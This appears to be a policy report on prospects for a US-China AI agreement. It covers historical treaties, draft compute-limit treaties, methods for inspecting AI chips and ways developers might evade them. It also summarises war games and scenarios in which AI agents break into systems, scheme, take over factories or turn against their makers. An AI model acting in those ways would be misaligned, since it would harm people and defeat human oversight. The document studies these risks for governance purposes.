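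When governments acted, cheap substitutes were already available for spray cans but not for most refrigerators. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial-scale production of the main replacement for refrigeration before 1993, but DuPont then announced that it would start by the end of 1990. Governments needed good reason to believe that substitutes were possible, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

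The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of the pattern Finnemore and Sikkink describe. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it, and eventually every UN member joined. But China and India joined only after richer countries had promised in 1990 to help pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals, so money explains some of the participation that the theory attributes to imitation.

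### An alarm that faded, and what the cases have in common

The first campaign against nuclear weapons, which began after Hiroshima, ended without a treaty, even though people had at least as much reason to fear nuclear war in 1950 as in 1958. *Nuclear Protest Movements* describes how American officials gave up planning for disarmament to fight the Korean War and build the hydrogen bomb, while the public often confused independent campaigners with Communist-led groups. The movement may have made governments more reluctant to use the bomb again, though this is hard to test.

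| Alarm | What people feared | What governments could keep | The other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Another atomic war | Very little under international control | Stalin wanted his own bomb | No treaty |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Fallout from anyone's tests | Underground tests | Khrushchev wanted a deal by 1963 | Partial ban after 9 years |
| Sputnik, 1957 | A rival's lead | Everything, since nobody asked for limits | Also building missiles | Faster race within a year |
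| Freeze movement, 1980 | War started by either side | Long-range missiles | Gorbachev wanted a deal | Treaty after 7 years |
| Ozone, 1974 | Skin cancer | Refrigeration with other chemicals | European producers slowly agreed | Treaty after 13 years |

Alarm led to restraint when people feared the technology itself more than the rival who had it, and when governments could give up something limited and keep what they valued most. It led to a race when people feared that the other side was winning. Boyer adds that Americans' opposition to nuclear tests weakened whenever tensions with Moscow rose. This suggests that the same person can hold both fears, and that which one matters more depends on whether there is a crisis.

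These cases cannot show how often public alarm changes policy, because people remember the ones that ended in something important. Historians have written much more about the test ban than about campaigns that disappeared after a year. With only five cases, almost any two or three features can also look decisive. The other side's willingness is a particularly weak condition, since every signed treaty had willing signatories by definition. It is useful only if outsiders can see it beforehand, as they could when the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in 1958 and again in 1985.

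### How 2026 compares

Americans in 2026 fear both AI accidents and falling behind China. The Hugging Face intrusion resembles Castle Bravo, because an American organisation lost control of its own experiment and a bystander suffered. But Trump tells voters that slowing down helps China, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The kind of shock that comes next could therefore matter a great deal. Another accident in an American laboratory would strengthen the case for limits, while a Chinese model that clearly beat every American one at hacking would probably weaken it, even if the model were equally dangerous to both countries.

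The harm from AI is much less visible than the harm from nuclear testing was in the 1950s, and nobody has found anything like strontium in milk. But OpenAI's agents also broke into a German website and an Australian health database, and DeLeo and colleagues would consider a series of incidents more promising than a single one. In September 2026, 77% of Americans told Quinnipiac that companies should slow or stop the development of powerful AI, the same share that supported the test moratorium in 1959. On Graham's scale, that should be enough to move the government. But a differently worded CBS question that month got only 55%, a majority that a popular president could defy at some political risk, so it is hard to say where AI belongs on the scale.

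The larger difference is in public attention. In July only 4% of Americans named AI as one of the country's two most important issues, compared with the 64% who put war first in 1959. Two of Downs's three conditions for a fading issue are also present, since few people have suffered from rogue AI so far and a great many benefit from AI products. The third condition, that the issue is boring, is clearly not met.

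An AI treaty also needs to let governments keep something, as the test ban let them keep testing underground. The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence but allow weaker systems under licence. Amodei has suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would require the leading countries to give up very little. They would give up more under his proposed limit on AI that improves itself without people, because they may expect the largest advantage from such systems. The test ban also shows the risk of an easy bargain. If Washington and Beijing agreed on the part that frightened people most, the public might lose interest while the laboratories continued work that could lead to loss of control.

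Company support looks stronger than it was for ozone, since the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slowdown before any treaty existed. But a slowdown suits their business less than limits on CFCs suited DuPont, which could expect to sell a replacement. An AI company that delays its next model has only its present models to sell, and competitors would soon match those. Leading companies might still gain from rules that slowed everyone, which is why critics such as Sacks suspect their motives.

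AI experts are less united than Haas's theory requires. Atmospheric scientists could measure chlorine and ozone over Antarctica, but AI researchers disagree about whether the misbehaviour they see in tests makes a permanent loss of control likely. Bengio's international report and the UN's scientific panel give governments a common source of advice, as the ozone negotiators had, but neither has yet produced the kind of measurement that led DuPont to drop its objections.

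Xi has spoken of keeping AI under human control, and both governments have agreed to a channel for communicating about incidents. But neither has given up as much as the Soviet Union did when it halted nuclear testing in 1958, so there is little sign yet of a partner ready to accept limits.

Time may be the most serious problem. The three treaties took seven, nine and 13 years, and an AI treaty that took as long from 2026 would arrive between 2033 and 2039. Two smaller measures, the test moratorium and the American ban on spray cans, each came about four years after the first alarm, which for AI would mean 2030. Three cases are far too few for a forecast, but it makes sense that Sputnik's effects took only months, because a frightened government can speed up its own programme without anyone else's consent.

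## Feasibility studies of international AI agreements

In 1958 scientists could tell American and Soviet leaders which nuclear tests would be detected by monitoring posts. Nobody can yet give Trump and Xi an equally firm answer about monitoring AI, but researchers have studied which promises inspectors could check, and they have written a detailed draft treaty and several more modest proposals.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

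The most detailed draft comes from the research institute MIRI, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They limit training by the amount of computation it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
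- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶, but both laws impose duties on developers and do not ban training.

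The MIRI treaty would give each government 120 days from the treaty's start to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. It would also ban research on better training methods and faster AI chips, because either would let a small cluster do the work of a large one.

The United States and China would form an executive council that must agree before inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site. Each could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which is close to the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946. Both would still gather their own intelligence, and a refusal would look suspicious. Penalties would range from sanctions to sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, and members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. China seems unlikely to keep that promise after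 American missiles hit a Chinese data centre, though the threat is more credible against a weaker state.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). That is a good objection to an American pause, which Scher and colleagues think would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, but a poor one to a treaty that also binds China. Amodei is a more serious critic because he shares much of MIRI's fear and still called a pause infeasible and undesirable in November.

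### More modest proposals

Red lines would forbid particular abilities or uses, regardless of how much computation they take. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline governments are about to miss. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) recommends shared warning signs with enforceable brakes, which would not require either government to trust the other. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) is also fairly hopeful about agreement on the worst dangers. But as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before a developer trains it. They would prefer to limit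 abilities, but they propose limiting computation because inspectors can measure it in advance.

A licensing and inspection agency would judge models case by case. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a moratorium, cites Guterres's support for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing in September 2026. The US government is the most important opponent, and Kratsios has rejected centralised international control. Even if a government were willing, the agency would need to know which models are safe, and Scher and colleagues doubt that regulators know this any better than companies do. China is meanwhile building up a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Its name suggests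 that it is more likely to coordinate than to inspect.

A commentary published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, proposes merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one into a joint laboratory. If the two countries merely promised to share their best models, either could hide a better one. A joint laboratory would reassure both as long as it stayed ahead of every other laboratory, so each government would still have to check that the other had no secret project. Scher and colleagues also object that a shared laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence just as a national one could, though they would consider a closely monitored joint project after researchers had solved the main safety problems.

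The journalist Sebastian Mallaby wants Washington to drop its chip controls in return for a joint effort to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states, according to Newser's *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on safety in good faith, so Washington should keep the talks narrow and put maximum pressure on China through export controls. The Shenzhen summit does not clearly support either position, since Xi kept discussing AI despite the tighter controls but made no concession that outsiders can check.

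The least demanding design is incident reporting with no limits on development. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy proposes that the two countries start by sharing information about risks and how to assess them, without expecting an agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. Even proposals like these have opponents in both US parties' foreign policy circles. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a channel with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks.

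Careful rules about what governments share could reduce the risk Blumenthal describes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises both governments not to reveal how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, and not to share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. A more basic weakness of accident reporting is that even a government that reports every accident promptly can develop AI as fast as it likes.

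### How inspectors could check a promise

Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and looked for methods that would work even against a state determined to cheat. Inspectors would have to establish that declared chips were used as their owner claims and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips.

To count AI chips, inspectors would start at the factories. So few companies make advanced AI chips and their memory that small teams could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. They would also need access to China's growing chip industry. To find chips already sold, governments could check sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than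 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors monitoring a data centre have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Chips exchange far more data during training, so slow cables between them can prevent large training runs while still allowing ordinary use. Devices on the network could also record the traffic, and power meters could show how hard the chips were working.

This distinction offers less protection than it did in 2025. Scher and colleagues judged that August that existing models did not seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. A year later, according to Amodei, AI was helping to build its successors. Chips that only run a model may therefore be doing research that the treaty forbids, and such research is much harder for inspectors to recognise.

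To let inspectors check a declared training run, a developer would submit its code, data and saved versions of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors could choose some stages, rerun them on a small cluster that both governments had secured, and see whether they got the same result. They would also add up the computation in all the declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate from power meter readings. If the declared total were much lower, that would suggest undeclared work. But repeated calculations can differ slightly even when nobody cheats, and a developer might design code or data to fool the partial rerun.

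AI researchers could help reveal treaty violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so a big secret project would need some people whom foreign agencies already know about. The treaty they propose would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and inspectors could interview researchers separately and look for contradictions. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state programme would probably risk far more than an American who exposed a company, so these methods may uncover more cheating in the United States than in China.

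*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which one team tries to evade the inspectors. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed such exercises as work to be done.

### How many chips a limit allows

How quickly a cluster could reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP depends on its number of chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and half that rate is a realistic, if optimistic, average in training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster an owner could leave unregistered, would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

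A developer who wanted to finish a 10²⁴ run faster, in 90 days, would need about 130 chips, which would have cost roughly $4 million in 2025. A 10²⁶ run in the same time would take about 13,000 chips. Intelligence agencies could probably find the larger cluster but might easily miss the smaller one.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, an ability that took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach at the start would take much less a few years later.

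| Years of progress | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 130 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 43 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 14 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 5 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 2 |

After two years, a developer could use an unregistered cluster to do in three months what the treaty was meant to prevent. Shortly after the fourth year, doing so would take less than 10²² FLOP, so the developer would not have to ask permission. Lower limits would delay this, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

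The pace could differ a lot from the estimate, because the treaty's ban on research might slow it and AI that helps with research might speed it up. A single discovery can also bring as much progress as years of ordinary research. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The limit on further training of existing models is weaker from the start. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, so someone could break that rule with chips that the treaty doesn't require them to register. Many people already have suitable open-weight models.

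### What is ready

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could eventually give fairly independent evidence.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Some chips already have basic versions | Designs that rivals trust and cannot tamper with |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | Reliable devices, and software that can detect undeclared work |
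| Power meters and other sensors | Engineers could add them to existing data centres | Secure clusters for reruns, and tests that catch faked code or data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Governments could start them now | Evidence that enough people would speak |
| Interviews with staff | Nuclear inspectors offer a precedent | A dependable way to recognise lies |
| National intelligence | Agencies can work without the rival's consent | Findings that other countries can check |

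The methods that depend on people are ready to use, but their value is uncertain. The technical methods could be more precise, but they are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

The best available time estimates are for chips. In 2024, Aarne and colleagues estimated that well-protected monitoring features would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues had seen little progress and thought development would take another two to five years, followed by one or two years to fit the features to existing chips. Together, these estimates imply completion between late 2028 and late 2032 if serious work had begun at once. An agreement could start sooner if inspectors lived at data centres and had chips switched off whenever they could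 not be sure of how they were being used, but this would cost much more.

The studies also cover different problems. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months, which suits a rule on the largest models. The MIRI treaty requires governments to find clusters of a few dozen chips. Solving the first problem would not show that the second can be solved.

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study of how the US and China could verify safety commitments. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

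### Obstacles in Washington and Beijing

American opponents of an agreement can argue that the United States does not need one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong chip controls and very strong security around model weights preserve the American lead. Preserving that lead would be hard because Chinese models are only months behind, and it would not protect against an accident in an American laboratory.

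Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust inspections. Chinese experts told Qi that Americans who favor slowing AI development and Americans who oppose a moratorium both want to contain China. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai say a January 2026 American rule that sends exported chips through the United States for testing increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. A monitoring feature inside an American chip would raise the same fears. Separate monitoring devices that engineers from both countries had examined should be easier to accept, even if they revealed less.

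The two governments could develop such devices together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), several of them from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined which kinds of joint research might spread dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. They found verification methods and shared protocols suitable for cooperation. Developing the devices together would also let each side check them for hidden access before relying on them.

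Some people think the United States must set its own AI rules before making any agreement with China. One good practical reason is that a president cannot promise inspectors access to a company's training records if no law lets the government see them. No American institution is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding whether they can be released, and China's many agencies leave a similar gap, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

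In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the claim that America should wait for China before regulating AI. He compares AI rules with pollution laws, which benefit Americans whatever China does. This argument works well for testing and incident reports, but less well for a limit on the speed of AI development.

Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, criticises Amodei's plan for treating China as the difficult last participant even though it already has an extensive system of registration, assessment and standards. But those rules hardly cover unreleased models, so Beijing would also need new powers.

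### Agreements without the two leaders

Middle powers could try to start an agreement without the United States and China. A group that includes Andrea Miotti of the campaign organisation ControlAI proposed in late 2025 that they sign their own treaty against superintelligence and restrict trade with any state that kept trying to build it. The pressure would grow as more countries joined. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could make the threat serious because they supply chips, and a coalition without them would have little to withhold. But all three depend on the United States, so they would take the greatest risk by joining.

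Smaller contributions look more realistic. Middle powers could pay for research on verification, test the methods in their own data centres and provide inspectors whom both leading powers accept. Scher and colleagues also mention moving important AI facilities to third countries, which could seize them if a great power left the treaty. Hosting these facilities would give a country influence but also make it an obvious target in a crisis.

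### The concentration of power

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give its enforcers unusual power. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China alone could amend the rules, while other members could only make recommendations. The two could limit the world's production of AI chips and might be able to switch off chips remotely. Their officials would also track where some AI researchers worked. A government could use this information to watch its critics or hold back a foreign competitor.

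Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a controlled superintelligence could leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. This is a fair warning about companies, but it is hard to reconcile with their belief that nobody yet knows how to control such a system. If they are right, the main danger without the treaty is a disaster rather than a dictatorship, so the case for accepting the treaty's powers depends mostly on how likely that disaster is.

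Baker and colleagues suggest more specific protections. Inspectors would watch only large-scale computing, monitoring equipment would reveal as little as possible about models and data, and several parties would have to approve any enforcement action. These protections are easiest to keep when training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips. If home computers become able to do it, enforcement would mean monitoring private homes, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

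## War games, scenarios and forecasts for the coming decade

A draft treaty can set out what inspectors would do, but it doesn't show whether a frightened president would sign it or order an attack instead. War games put people in an imaginary crisis so that researchers can watch what they argue about and decide. Scenarios describe one possible future in detail so that readers can look for steps that seem wrong. Only forecasts estimate the probability of events, and anyone can check them after the deadline. If half the teams in a war game attacked China, that would not mean a 50% chance of war, because the designers chose the crisis.

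### War games

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players run governments such as the United States and China, or AI developers such as Alphabet and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble sustaining them. An unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The study relies on facilitators' impressions, so it is better evidence of recurring patterns than of how often players raced or cooperated.

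RAND's exercises are shorter, at two hours each. In them, 10 to 16 people advise the US president on an AI crisis, which usually gets worse halfway through. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game about a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Players first learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in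 exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had heard the same briefing, so better intelligence about China would not have been enough to make them agree.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and 33 analysts. It began with a fictional cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. In the second half, they learned that AI agents had acted on their own and were taking over factories.

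This supports the case for the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. But all the players were advising the American president, so the exercise cannot show whether Chinese leaders would use the channel, or whether they would suspect the United States of the attack.

According to Girven, RAND aims for preparedness rather than prediction, and Smith and colleagues leave the search for trends across many runs to later work. The published reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating what percentage of players chose to race, cooperate or fight.

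Newer exercises have concentrated on misuse and accidents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten games with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Unlike the American games, the European ones let middle powers make decisions.

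Experiments with simpler rules can test one idea at a time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired anonymous participants as rival companies. Each player chose safe or unsafe development in each of at least five rounds, and the player with the most development steps at the end won. Falling behind made players take more risks, as some race models predict. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, because a president who loses a race has much more at stake than a participant in an experiment.

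AI models can also play war games, and they can play thousands, far more than any group of officials could. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put Claude, GPT and Gemini models in charge of fictional states in nuclear crises. GPT tended towards optimism and Gemini towards scheming, so the results depend on which model plays. The models have also learned from human writing about strategy, so their play may repeat the theories that researchers want to test.

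### Two fast scenarios and a slow one

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to do a growing share of its research. China combines its AI projects in 2026, steals an OpenBrain model and stays close behind. In late 2027 researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down.

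In the "race" ending, the committee overseeing OpenBrain continues development because it fears China, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to designs whose reasoning people can read. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's system is weaker and does not share its makers' aims. The United States then offers China resources in space in return for cooperation, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025). *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* points out that even the better ending leaves enormous power with a few people.

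Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers had to trade off plausibility against detail, because vague statements are more likely to come true. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later, so readers who took the title as a firm date misunderstood it.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios ranging from an AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In one slower passage, companies release AI agents that still struggle with long-term planning and get lost in "online rabbit holes". If agents stayed like that, companies would adopt AI one task at a time, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have much reason to expect a sudden, permanent defeat. This picture of agents already looks dated, since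 by May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, but it is still quite possible that the rest of the economy will adopt AI slowly.

Kokotajlo and colleagues have also described the future they would prefer. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, recommends that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work. Verification makes the deal possible, but Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that it doesn't settle who keeps the lead. China gets access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The objection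 is serious because the plan requires both governments to accept roughly equal power as well as inspectors.

### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70–90%, depending on the measures. It also graded several predictions for 2026:

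| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Assessment in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese models are about six months behind | Roughly right |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | Still reasonable |
| China merges its AI projects and gives compute high priority | Apparently not |
| The leading American company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Probably not, because AI agents could get past the defences at OpenAI and Anthropic |
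| AI becomes much more important to the public | The largest error on the chosen survey measure |

The forecasters think they chose a poor measure of public attention, and that AI matters more to people than it did a year earlier. But polls asking people to name the country's main problems suggest that the poor measure explains only part of the forecasting error.

*AI 2027* has therefore predicted AI progress better than it has predicted how governments would respond. The same may be true of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted the US government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* found no such project in June 2026, though the deadline had not passed.

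In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep.

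The apparent five-month lead over *AI 2027* does not necessarily extend to all of the scenario's predictions. The November figure measures only how much AI speeds up AI research at one company, while the August grade combined several measures. If the true acceleration were near 1.3, most of the lead would disappear.

The forecasters' dates have also moved in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards that view during 2025, then back towards earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but governments should hesitate to build policy around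 a particular year.

These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A government can use them to estimate how long it has to act, but they don't predict whether it will do so.

### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

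The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying these figures gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, but these results are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

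Experts gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and another 35% chance that its effect would be like electricity's.

Metaculus is a website that lets anyone submit forecasts and publishes a combined estimate. The table below compares its figures with the panel's, including those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The treaty estimate comes from Metaculus's *Forecasting AI Futures*.

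| Question | Forecasters and date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In what year will most panellists agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100? | Panel, April–May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
| "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" | Metaculus, about 1,700 forecasters, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 |
| Will AI cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? | Panel, May–June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
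| Will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030? | Panel, May–June 2026 | 50% for both groups |
| Will the US and China be party to an AI treaty "that controls or monitors AI development"? | Metaculus, 140 forecasters, August 2025 | 16% for 2030, 25% for 2035 |

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions, neither of which describes superintelligence. The Metaculus question requires one system to pass a short list of tests, while the panel's definition requires AI to do nearly all office work at a reasonable price.

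The treaty estimate had fallen since October 2024, when Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* stood at 20% for 2030 and 30% for 2035. Both figures are out of date because they predate the Hugging Face intrusion and the three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026. The September agreement on talks and alerts may not count as a treaty for this question, since it neither controls nor monitors AI development. A similar Metaculus question gave 40% for 2035, but only two people had answered it.

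Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the institute's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2040 at 60%. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

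Experts may also be underestimating how soon governments will act. On 12 June, two days after the panel's risk survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This came close to a restriction on release, which experts had given only a 25% chance by 2028, but it did not count as one because the models were already out.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s*… (2025), found a problem with one of the panel's best-known numbers, the institute's reported 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone could answer 23% and be certain that most panellists would choose something slower, so the figure is not a probability.

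Since these surveys, several well-known observers have moved to much earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, covers experts who think it could come in 2027. Many sceptics remain. Much of the November shift followed a single METR report, so it is weaker evidence than if as many people had reached the same view independently.

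### Four conditional paths to 2036

The four paths below are a synthesis of the evidence from polls, diplomacy, capability measures and history, and not a published forecast.

Managed rivalry with limited agreements would require the least change from conditions in late 2026. The United States and China would keep competing over chips and models but share warnings about accidents. By 2036 they might also have common safety tests and a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, but no limit on training. This is probably the most likely path if AI improves steadily and causes no disaster. It would be much harder to sustain if AI research accelerated as sharply as Lifland and colleagues expect, because each government would fear missing its last chance to lead.

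A binding limit would probably come only after a disaster. The expert panel's answers imply about a 30% chance by 2035 of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Many such events would lead to domestic rules rather than a treaty. A treaty would require both governments to agree on the cause, and RAND's players show how badly that could go if Washington blamed Beijing. Metaculus forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient even after an AI disaster that killed over a million people, though only 22 had answered. Past treaties took seven years or more after the first alarm, so a disaster in the early 2030s would leave little time to reach one before 2036 unless inspectors already had working methods.

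An unchecked race could begin without any new hostility. If American officials believed that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research, or Chinese officials believed the same of an American one, they might abandon talks and drop safety checks that slow them down. The race could end in a lasting advantage for one state, sabotage, loss of control, or a stalemate between two states with similar systems.

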